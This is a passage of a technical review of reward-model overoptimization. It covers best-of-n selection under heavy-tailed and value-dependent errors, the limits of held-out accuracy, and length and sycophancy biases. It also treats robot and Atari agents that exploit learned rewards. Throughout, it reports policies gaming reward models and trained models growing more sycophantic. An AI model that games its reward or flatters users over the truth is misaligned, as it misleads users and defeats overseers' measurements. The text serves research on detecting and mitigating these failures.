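Suppose the chance that an error exceeds x is x⁻³ for large x. One output in a billion then has an error above 1,000. A policy could raise the probability of those outputs to one in a thousand, which would raise its average reward by at least 1. The cost in KL divergence would be only about

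0.001 × log(0.001 / 10⁻⁹) ≈ 0.014

The policy could gain at least as much reward from errors further into the tail, above a million, with a KL divergence of about 0.00003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever the reward is heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the true value is light-tailed, such a policy can be no better than the reference policy in the limit. If the errors were normally distributed, making errors above 1,000 that common would require a KL divergence of about 500 nats.

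The construction also shows that a policy can have a small KL divergence from the reference policy and still produce some unusual outputs. KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small when the policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy but occasionally produces something the reference policy would write once in a billion attempts.

Kwa and colleagues also consider an optimizer that accepts any output whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value returns to its starting level as the threshold rises, because the highest scores then come from huge errors. If the error is still independent but has a sufficiently light tail, and the true value has no upper bound, the average true value grows without limit.

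A simple example shows how this produces a peak under best-of-n. Suppose the reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 outputs exactly right and overrates the other by 100, whatever its true value. True values again have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With 100 draws, the sample usually contains no overrated output, and the winner's true value averages about 2.3. With 1,000 draws, the sample contains at least one overrated output 63% of the time, and an overrated output then wins, so the average drops to about 1.4. With 3,000 draws, it is about 0.9. Every candidate comes from the reference policy, and the overrated ones are no worse on average than the others, so the decline comes entirely from selection.

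With 10,000 draws, the average recovers to about 1.5, because the sample then contains about ten overrated outputs and the best of them is selected. This recovery is a counterexample to a theorem in Khalaf and colleagues, which states that the curve for any bounded true reward has at most one turning point. Limiting the true values to between −10 and 10 would make them bounded and hardly change these figures. If the error were truly heavy-tailed, there would always be a larger error to find, so the average would not recover in this way.

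Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models have heavy tails. They used Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and both Starling and a smaller reward model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens. The scores for the chat responses looked approximately normal, as did the smaller model's scores for the random strings. Starling's scores for the random strings were ambiguous.

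A direct search for strings that Starling would score highly found one that scored about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for the chat model's responses, but the chat model would almost never have written it. A policy that used it for 1% of its answers would have gained only about 0.02 in average reward, while adding about 13 nats of KL divergence from the chat model. This is an off-manifold exploit, and a KL penalty would outweigh the reward it gains. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so it does not rule out better ones.

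*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also reports that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so it adds heavy-tailed errors artificially to study them. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, so heavy tails are a less likely explanation for the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. But Kwa and colleagues note that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

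### Errors that are larger for worse outputs

Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the errors in Gao and colleagues' experiments depended on the true value. They give an example in which every error is normally distributed and the reward model is right on average at every true value. True values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Outputs with a true value between −1 and 1 receive an error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other outputs receive the correct score.

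A proxy score of 4 almost always comes from a mediocre output with a large error, because outputs really worth 4 are so rare. The average true value is about 0.9 among outputs with a proxy score of 2, about 0.45 at a score of 3 and about 0.3 at a score of 4. Kwa and colleagues give the limit for extreme scores as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1, because the mediocre outputs with true values closest to 1 need the smallest errors to reach those scores. With either limit, selecting harder for proxy score first raises the average true value and then lowers it, even though every output is within the reference policy's distribution.

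Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, derive a more general rule. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of outputs that score higher than a share u of the reference policy's outputs. The average true reward of the best of n is then

∫ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1

As n grows, the factor nuⁿ⁻¹ puts nearly all its weight on the highest ranks. At n = 64, almost half the winners come from the top 1%. Gui and colleagues prove that the best-of-n curve can fall only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that higher-ranked outputs are worse on average over some range. The curve has no more turning points than Q. These results apply to heavy tails, dependent errors and unfamiliar outputs, since all of them affect best-of-n only through Q.

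They also prove that if normally distributed errors vary most at one level of quality, the selected output's true reward approaches that level as n grows. If errors are largest for the worst outputs, best-of-n eventually does worse than choosing at random. In their simulations of this case, the true reward fell by as much as 1.94 standard deviations from its peak within 512 draws. One of the failing proxies still ranked pairs of outputs correctly 83% of the time, so good accuracy on ordinary pairs did not prevent the failure.

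Dependence does not always produce a peak. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, consider a true value and an error that are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. When the proxy score exceeds a high threshold m, the average true value is close to

m (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

If the true value varies more than the error, the expected true value keeps rising with m, whatever the covariance. If the error varies more and has a strongly negative covariance with the true value, a + c can be negative, in which case the expected true value falls from the start. Under joint normality, the expected true value is linear in the score, so a rise followed by a fall requires the relation between value and error to change as scores increase.

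The second example combines heavy tails with dependence between error and true value. Large errors occur mainly on low-value outputs, and as optimization increases, the true value falls to its minimum instead of returning to its average. With this kind of dependence, lighter tails speed up the decline, so they are not always safer.

These examples weaken the case for blaming unfamiliar text, but they do not show that Gao and colleagues were wrong. A reward model may make large errors about bad text precisely when the output is unfamiliar, so the dependence between error and value could result from extrapolation. Kwa and colleagues leave open why completions with high error had low value. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes it as an open question which kinds of training error cause overoptimization.

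### Results from newer models

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-reward experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of responses from a Qwen3 policy. They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n.

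This peak rose roughly in proportion to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 99.0% for a formula with log M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The pattern held when random mistakes were added to the labels and when an idealized form of reinforcement learning replaced best-of-n. The growth is slow, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only about 40%.

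Aouad and colleagues explain it with a model of pure selection. Each response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and the comparisons show which of the responses in them are better. The average gain over the reference policy can then be at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. Past a certain point, a larger K is of no use because the comparisons do not contain enough information to pick better responses.

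The good fit suggests that selection accounts for much of the rise and for the height of the peak, but it doesn't explain the fall afterwards. In the theory, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons, so optimizing it never lowers the average gold reward. A real reward model must make some other kind of error for the curve to turn down. The formula therefore fits the early part of a proxy-gold curve but doesn't support either explanation of the later part over the other.

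Gui and colleagues looked for declines on tasks where a program or answer key can check the result. They generated 256 answers to each problem in two sets of math problems and scored them with four reward models. When a reward model saw both the question and the answer, none of the curves showed a statistically clear decline.

When the reward model Tulu scored only answers to the harder problems, its best result came at n = 4 instead of n = 64. By n = 256, the share of correct answers had fallen 6 percentage points from its peak. The top 1% of answers by score were 3.1 points less likely than average to be correct, whereas before this restriction they had been 5.4 points more likely.

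The candidate answers were identical in both conditions, so the decline did not come from the policy writing stranger text. When Gui and colleagues masked the question but kept the usual conversation format, the clear decline disappeared. This suggests that the unfamiliar format contributed to the errors, and that the missing question alone does not explain them, even though a reward model needs the question to judge an answer properly. If so, the reward model failed by extrapolating on ordinary answers. This evidence comes from one reward model on one set of problems, and the same change of format caused no clear decline on the easier set.

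They also analysed public data with 32 responses per prompt, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and code. Failures were rare and all involved code. Modern reward models thus often remain reliable under moderate best-of-n selection, at least on tasks with checkable answers. The data could not, however, reveal problems that appear only when n is above 32.

The same selection effect appears outside language models. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied best-of-n to models that turn images and instructions into actions. As n grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose predicted scores were too high.

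### Reading a proxy-gold curve

The table shows which features of a best-of-n curve are possible under four kinds of error.

| Feature of the curve | Independent normal error | Independent heavy-tailed error | Error that depends on true value | Error on unfamiliar outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward rises, but less than proxy reward | Yes | Yes, at first | Possible | Possible |
| Gold reward peaks and then falls | No | Yes | Possible | Possible |
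| Gold reward falls below its starting level | No | No | Possible | Possible |

A growing gap between the learned and true rewards is the least informative feature, because every kind of error can produce it. If the true reward peaks and then falls, independent normal error can't be the whole cause. If it falls below its starting level, independent error of any shape can't be the whole cause. When errors are independent of true value, a higher true value can only improve an output's chance of being selected, so the selected output is on average no worse than a random one.

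The last two columns are the same, so the shape of the curve cannot show whether the harmful errors are on ordinary or unfamiliar outputs. The effects of reward-model size and training data do not show this either. A later peak under a KL penalty is also inconclusive, because it may only mean that optimization was slower.

The value of n at which a best-of-n curve starts to fall is more useful. Selection multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most n, so a set that makes up a share s of the winners must make up at least s/n of the reference policy's outputs. In the Tulu experiment, any kind of answer that made up 6% of the winners at n = 256 must have made up at least one in 4,300 of the reference policy's answers. An investigator could find examples by reading high-scoring answers from an ordinary sample. A decline that appears only at n = 60,000 may involve outputs about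 200 times rarer.

A curve that hasn't turned down gives limited reassurance. Gui and colleagues show that problems confined to the top-ranked fraction δ of outputs have little effect on the curve until n approaches 1/δ. In their simulations, one heavy-tailed error produced no decline within 512 draws, although the theory guarantees a decline eventually.

Comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning can also help separate selection from extrapolation, if the two are matched on proxy reward instead of KL divergence. If gold reward holds up under best-of-n but collapses under reinforcement learning at the same proxy reward, the trained policy has probably found outputs that the reference policy rarely or never produces. If gold reward falls similarly under both, errors on outputs that ordinary sampling can produce may be enough to explain the decline. Either way, the investigator still has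 to read the selected outputs and check how likely the reference policy was to produce them.

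## Finding reward errors on ordinary outputs

A reward model can score ordinary outputs incorrectly before anyone optimizes against it. Researchers usually check for this by measuring held-out accuracy. They set aside some human comparisons, train the reward model on the rest, and count how often it gives the higher score to the response that people preferred, which would be 50% of the time with random guessing.

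### Accuracy on new comparisons

*DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on prompts for which people had compared two chatbot answers. It left out ties, so every pair had a human-preferred answer.

| Prompts | Pairs | Proprietary reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| General | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

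*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly measures correctness instead of agreement with raters. In five of its six domains, a reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. The best reward model averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at recognizing on-topic answers, but only 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". If its errors on the three bad answers were independent, a score of 66.3% would mean that it scored the good answer above any one bad answer about 87% of the time.

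A program checks whether each answer obeys a precise instruction, so differences in taste cannot explain those failures. The answers are ordinary outputs in the sense that language models produced them when responding normally, but they may still differ from the answers in the comparisons that trained each reward model.

### How much of the shortfall is disagreement

If 70% of people prefer one response and 30% prefer the other, no reward model can predict a random rater's choice more than 70% of the time. Let p be the share of people who prefer the first response. Two random raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the best possible accuracy is the larger of p and 1 − p. If raters agree on an average share a of comparisons, the best possible accuracy over all of them lies between

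a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The lower value applies if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the upper value applies if people disagree equally on every pair.

*IsoVRBench* (2026), a study of reward models for video, shows how much this ceiling can vary. Raters comparing videos from three trained generators agreed only 59.4% of the time, so the formula puts the best possible accuracy on those comparisons between 59% and 72%. Other pairs differed by one controlled change, such as a weaker generator, and people chose correctly on 84% to 100% of them, depending on the change. They beat the best of nine reward models on every change, and on all but two the gap exceeded the uncertainty from rating only 45 pairs. Most of the reward models' shortfall on those pairs was therefore model error.

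Model error is harder to separate from disagreement among people for text. On the general prompts in *DualEval*, the proprietary model was right 14.6 percentage points more often than the public one on the same pairs. Apart from chance variation in the sample, about that much of the public model's 40-point shortfall must be its own error. The remaining 26 points could be model error or disagreement among people.

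*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) looked at the pairs on which reward models disagree most. Language model judges matched the human verdicts 92.5% to 94.5% of the time, apparently on those same pairs. If so, most of the pairs had a fairly clear answer, and at least one of the reward models that disagreed on each pair was wrong.

On open-ended questions, reward models can match human preferences less well when people disagree with each other. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.246 between human preference scores and those of a 70-billion-parameter reward model over 500 examples, and 0.108 on a subset where people disagreed more. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that ratings often form separate clusters instead of scattering around an average. A single score cannot match two opposed groups of raters, so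 whether that score is an error depends on whose judgement the reward model is supposed to represent.

### Misfitted labels and mistaken labels

A reward model can fail to learn the pattern in its labels, which is a fitting error. It can also learn the pattern well when the labels favour the worse response, which is a label error. More data of the same kind reduces fitting errors but not label errors.

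Random mistakes in labelling mostly cause fitting errors. Suppose a careful rater would choose response A with probability p, and a share η of labels are wrong at random. Response A then wins with probability

p + η(1 − 2p)

If p is above one half and η is below one half, the result is still above one half. The mistakes make the preference look weaker without reversing it, so a reward model can learn the right ranking from enough comparisons. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half the training labels with random ones lowered average accuracy on a standard benchmark from 84.3% to 75.7%.

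Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove raters' systematic mistakes. Suppose 62% of raters prefer a flattering wrong answer to a plain correct one. The estimate of that share has a standard error of about 5 percentage points with 100 comparisons and about 0.5 points with 10,000, so with more data the reward model can learn the wrong ranking with little statistical uncertainty. Taking the majority vote of five raters increases the error, because the flattering answer then wins 72% of the time. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) makes a related distinction between noise that is the same for every comparison and noise that depends on the comparison.

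*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that human labels disagreed with the programmed reward in 60% and 55% of cases on two robot-hand datasets. A reward model that fitted those labels perfectly would rank most pairs wrongly by the programmed reward, though the raters may have been judging something other than what that reward measures.

Estimates of label noise don't always separate random mistakes from systematic ones. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons, are noisy. If 39% of the labels were wrong at random, even a perfect reward model would agree with only 61% of the dataset's labels. But Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, cite an accuracy of about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter model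 on this data. Unless the comparisons used to measure that accuracy are much cleaner than the rest, either the noise estimate is too high or many of the labels counted as noise follow a pattern that a reward model can learn.

### Longer answers

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied length bias on three datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers, Stack Exchange contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains replies that a language model wrote to be better or worse. The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset, then optimized a policy against it with reinforcement learning.

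To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, they grouped answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. They also trained policies with a reward that depended only on length. Language models acting as judges compared both kinds of policy with the starting policy.

| Measurement | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer is longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
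| Reward model's held-out accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, always choosing the longer answer gave 55.7% accuracy, and the trained reward model was only about 6 points more accurate. Nearly all the reward gained during optimization came from longer answers. The judges may also favour length, but that cannot fully explain the win rates, because the longest of eight answers from the starting policy won only 48% of the time, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained policy's.

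Some of the preference for length may be legitimate, because a longer answer can be more informative. But Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models also favored the longer answer in most of their confident mistakes. The models had low confidence on most training pairs, and in the pairs they ranked confidently, they usually ranked the longer answer higher. This reliance on length is a fitting error in addition to any bias in the labels.

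Balancing the data by length did not reliably fix the problem. On WebGPT, it removed the correlation but lowered accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation remained at 0.62, so an imbalance in the labels was not its only source.

Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation between length and reward across eight answers to the same prompt, so the length bias was present in the normal range of responses. Optimization then raised the WebGPT policy's average answer length from 100 tokens to 230, largely outside the policy's starting range. Answers in the WebGPT comparisons used to train the reward model averaged 169 tokens, so the new answers may have been less unusual for the reward model than for the policy.

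### Agreeable answers

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's mistake. Sharma and colleagues tested whether preference labels encourage it. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model using only these features predicted 71.3% of the human choices, about as many as the 52-billion-parameter model did.

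Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest. No single feature changed a response's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that probability. The labels therefore favor agreement slightly on average, but we can't tell from that average how often agreement beats truth when the two conflict.

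To test that conflict, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions. For each one, they wrote or generated three kinds of reply to a user who believed it. The first only corrected the user, the second also explained the correction, and the third agreed persuasively. They scored the replies with the preference model used to train Claude 2. This preference model had learned from a mix of human and AI judgments.

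The preference model scored the agreeable reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeable reply above the explained correction 45% of the time. Five crowd-workers also judged each pair of agreeable and explained replies. They usually chose the truthful one, but did so less often as the misconceptions became harder. They did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, so some of their errors came from being unable to tell which reply was true, not from wanting agreement.

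The agreeable replies were unusually persuasive because Sharma and colleagues sampled 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that another preference model scored highest. The 45% figure therefore applies to replies that a search can find, not to typical conversations.

They also used best-of-n to look for truthful replies from a model prompted to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, a perfect judge choosing from 4,096 replies returned a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, presumably because none of the replies was truthful. The Claude 2 preference model returned a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. So on roughly half of these misconceptions, it chose a sycophantic reply even though the sample contained a truthful one.

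Sharma and colleagues measured three kinds of sycophancy. With ordinary prompts and up to 32 samples, best-of-n with the Claude 2 preference model reduced two of them, but some kinds increased during reinforcement learning. Adding a request for truthfulness to the conversation made the same preference model favour truthful replies more often, which suggests that its usual scores did not fully reflect its ability to detect truth.

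### Biases in newer reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including one that led the *RewardBench 2* rankings. An older model favoured long answers to school mathematics problems. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and this correction probably introduced the new error.

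All five models also favoured confident wording. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The researchers reduced the biases on length, uncertainty and answer position by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal activity. Sycophancy and preferences for the style of particular language models were harder to remove.

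Removing one bias can also make a policy exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty while optimizing a 3-billion-parameter policy against a leading reward model. The answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

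Sycophancy also persisted in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter policy against a reward model trained on HH-RLHF. The policy's sycophancy rate, measured by whether it keeps correct answers when users disagree, rose from 34.1% to 67.6%. A KL penalty reduced the rate to 53.8%, and averaging several reward models reduced it to 49.8%. Both are still well above the starting rate, as the on-manifold explanation predicts. Beigi and colleagues point out that reward models trained on the same data share its biases, so disagreement between them can miss these errors.

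*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent before post-training but present in every post-trained checkpoint. Post-training includes supervised examples as well as preference optimization, so this result does not show that reward models are the cause. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) notes that studies of sycophancy do not measure whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic.

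### Correct labels and the wrong cause

A reward model can also learn the wrong rule from correct labels. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied three simulated robot tasks with known true rewards: reaching a target, feeding a person and scratching an itch. They generated good and bad attempts by adding varying amounts of noise to an expert policy, then used the true reward to label 52,326 comparisons. The reward model's inputs contained everything needed to work out the true reward.

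They trained a reward model on the comparisons and optimized one policy against it and another against the true reward.

| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward gave a higher score to the policy trained on it than to the policy trained on the true reward. The optimizer did find behaviour that the learned reward scored highly, so a weak optimizer cannot explain the failures.

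In the feeding task, most attempts approached the person's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to score the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have used the distance. If the spoon moves from 10 centimetres in front of the mouth to 2 centimetres in front, both measures improve by 8 centimetres. If it continues to 10 centimetres behind the mouth, the distance returns to 10 centimetres, but the signed difference keeps improving. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it.

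In the reaching task, the true reward depended on the distance to the target and on how much force the robot used. The reward model also received the robot's joint angles and speeds, and the optimized robot folded its arm and spun quickly. Removing these irrelevant inputs greatly improved the policy. It also slightly improved the reward model's held-out accuracy, so the comparisons contained some evidence against the wrong rule the model had learned.

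This error can occur even when the labels are correct and the model fits typical comparisons. More comparisons from the same source would help only if they included enough cases where the right and wrong rules disagree. Tien and colleagues found that held-out accuracy did not strongly predict how good the resulting policy was. Some reward models with more than 99% accuracy still led to poor policies.

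### Why a low average error does not guarantee a good result

Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that a learned reward with low expected error on the training distribution does not guarantee low regret after optimization. Regret is the true reward lost by optimizing the learned reward instead of the true one.

Suppose a prompt has 10,000 equally likely responses whose true rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The reward model scores all of them correctly except one, which has a true reward of 0 but gets a score of 2. The average error is only 0.0002, and the reward model ranks 99.98% of pairs correctly. But an optimizer that returns the highest-scoring response picks the worthless one every time, so the regret is 1, the largest possible.

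For a more general bound, let r be the learned reward, R the true reward and D(y) the probability of response y in training. Let ŷ be the response with the highest learned reward and y* the one with the highest true reward. Since r(ŷ) is at least as high as r(y*),

R(y*) − R(ŷ) ≤ |r(y*) − R(y*)| + |r(ŷ) − R(ŷ)| ≤ ε / min{D(y*), D(ŷ)}

where ε is the average error over D. A small enough ε does guarantee low regret, but it has to be small compared with the probability of a single response. With 10,000 equally likely responses, keeping the regret below 0.1 would require an average error below 0.00001. A 200-token response whose tokens each have probability one half has a total probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, so for language models the guarantee has no practical value.

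A KL penalty can prevent the failure if it is strong enough. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

In the example with 10,000 responses, β = 0.2 gives the worthless response a probability of about 7%, and the average true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Lowering β to 0.1 raises that probability to about 96%, and the average true reward falls to 0.04. The reward model and its held-out accuracy are the same in both cases.

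Held-out accuracy doesn't measure the size of each mistake or how strongly an optimizer will favour it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) concludes that accuracy alone may not be enough to predict overoptimization. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed test distribution can always distinguish successfully removing a bias from moving it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true reward. They show that the tester can tell these outcomes apart by also measuring the optimized policy's responses and tracking several possible biases.

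### Whether this counts as an on-manifold failure

In the example, optimization without a penalty moves the policy from 10,000 equally likely responses to just one, a KL divergence of about 9.2. But that response had a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the training distribution, so it is an on-manifold error. A shift in the policy's distribution therefore does not show that any individual response was outside the training data's distribution. The errors on Gilmer and colleagues' spheres are also rare but on the data manifold.

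Missing data may still cause the error, as with the very rare winners in Gao and colleagues' largest searches. If the overrated response appears about once in 10,000 samples, a training set of 10,000 random responses has a 37% chance of not containing it. The reward model would then have to estimate its value from other responses. If the training set did contain the response with a correct label, the reward model failed to fit it.

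Almost any string is possible in real text, so whether the optimizer left the data depends on whether the response was probable enough for ordinary sampling to find it in a search of that size.

The length and sycophancy biases are clearer cases of errors on ordinary outputs, because they affect comparisons between common kinds of answer. A policy can exploit them by producing more of one kind, without finding a rare response. The robot failures are closer to the off-manifold explanation. Tien and colleagues report that the robot moved behind the person's head in few, if any, of the training attempts at feeding, and that optimization drove the policies off the reward model's training distribution. The wrong rule worked well on ordinary attempts and became harmful when the robot moved to places where the training data had few or no counterexamples.

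## Finding reward errors on outputs unlike the training data

The robots in Tien and colleagues' experiments failed after optimization led them into states that the comparisons barely covered. If the off-manifold explanation is right, such failures should be common, and a simple counting argument gives a reason to expect them.

### Why the highest score may belong to a foreign output

Suppose a reward model has learned correct scores for G good outputs, and M foreign outputs had no influence on its training. If the foreign outputs' scores were independent draws from the same distribution as the good outputs' scores, every output would be equally likely to have the highest score. The highest score would then belong to a foreign output with probability

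M / (M + G)

For text, M is enormous. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁰² strings of 20 tokens, nearly all of them meaningless. An optimizer that could search every string would almost certainly return nonsense.

The architecture, the training method and any regularization favour some of the functions that fit the data over others. Networks would not generalize without this preference, called inductive bias, but the argument treats the learned function as a random choice among all the functions that fit.

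For example, suppose people like longer answers up to 300 words and then like them less. If the comparisons include answers on both sides of 300 words, a quadratic curve fitted to them peaks near 300 and gives lower scores to all longer answers, however many there are. If no answer in the comparisons exceeds 200 words, a straight line may fit about as well, and it gives the longest possible answer the highest score. The number of answers unlike the training data is similar in both cases, so that number doesn't determine where the maximum is. However, inductive bias has to prevent very high scores on every such answer the optimizer can reach, because the optimizer needs to find only one exception.

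Optimists reply that more capable reward models may become robust enough. These models would have to generalize well over the whole input space, which is harder than resisting small changes to ordinary inputs. Optimists also reply that the highest-scoring output might be close enough to a good one to be acceptable.

Developers can also collect new judgments as the policy discovers exploits. This fails if the agent plans an exploit without testing it and does serious harm on the first attempt. Developers can instead use a detector to penalize unfamiliar outputs, which it only has to recognize, not score. But the detector is also learned, so the optimizer can exploit errors in it too, and it penalizes good outputs that are new.

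### New agents trained on frozen Atari rewards

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) trained agents to play nine video games without seeing the score. A reward model learned from comparisons between clips about 1.7 seconds long. In most experiments, a program made these comparisons using the true score. The agent and the reward model trained together for 50 million steps, so the reward model kept receiving comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour.

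The researchers then froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the original ones. The new agents' predicted reward rose during training while their true score collapsed. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces this result as an example of an agent gaming its reward model.

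Neither paper shows that the new agents reached states unlike the training data. Leike and colleagues suggest adversarial inputs as one possible source of such failures. Ibarz and colleagues instead point to timing. Their reward models matched the true score less closely over short intervals than over long ones, and they say an agent can exploit this in games where the reward model misjudges when points are earned.

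Suppose a player earns points by picking up a jewel, but the reward model gives credit for the moments just before the pickup. An agent could gain predicted reward by repeatedly stepping towards the jewel and away from it, without ever picking it up. The reward model scores four frames at a time, and each group of four could resemble groups in the comparisons, even though the repetition would be new. The exploit would then be an on-manifold error if the inputs are groups of frames, but an off-manifold error if they are whole games.

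Gaps in the data are still plausible because the 6,800 comparisons covered at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of the agent's experience. The rate of new comparisons also fell by a factor of about 11 between the beginning and end of training.

How well a reward model fitted its comparisons did not predict whether it would fail. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the training loss stayed fairly close to the lowest possible value, yet the new agents failed. In Enduro, the loss was more than four times the minimum, but the frozen reward model did not do much worse there.

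### Errors in a room that the data seldom covered

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied the link between missing data and failure more directly. One of their environments has two rooms joined by a doorway, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents spent most of their time there, so the comparisons contained little about the outer room.

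The environment was small enough for the researchers to inspect the learned reward in every state. Single reward models gave some outer states high scores by accident, sometimes higher than any in the inner room. When new agents trained on these frozen reward models, some did better than the original agents, but nearly as many did much worse and earned almost nothing.

Averaging five reward models removed these failures without noticeably changing the original agents' performance. If the five models' errors outside the training data are independent, averaging divides their standard deviation by √5, or about 2.2, so accidentally high scores are less likely to exceed the correct ones.

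This is the clearest evidence that a new agent can fail because of reward errors outside the data, but the setting is unusually favourable to the counting argument. Each state had its own input to the network, which was 1 in that state and 0 in all others. Training therefore gave no gradient to the first-layer weights for a state that never appeared in the comparisons, and the inputs contained no information about which states were similar. A language model can use similarities between words and sentences, so its errors on unfamiliar text may be less random.

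McKinney and colleagues also tested HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, where inputs do have meaningful similarities. They varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Longer training improved the original agents but made the new agents worse. The comparisons from longer training mostly showed good running, while those from shorter training covered a wider range of performance.

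The researchers suggest that the reward model overfitted to good running and gave poor guidance to a new agent that could not yet run. They did not find a similar effect of training time in their small environments, and they do not know whether the Atari failures have the same cause.

Reward errors outside the training data do not always harm a new agent. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), adding a second goal to a grid world distorted a learned reward's outputs. Agents trained on the learned reward still did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, because the learned reward still favoured the right behaviour.

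A frozen reward function can also work for training new agents. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used human-style preference feedback to learn a correction to a faulty reward function. New agents trained on the repaired reward performed almost optimally in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. The paper still recommends training a new agent for the same number of steps as the agent used during the repair, because longer optimization may find errors the repair did not cover.

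### Gibberish that scores above GPT-5's answers

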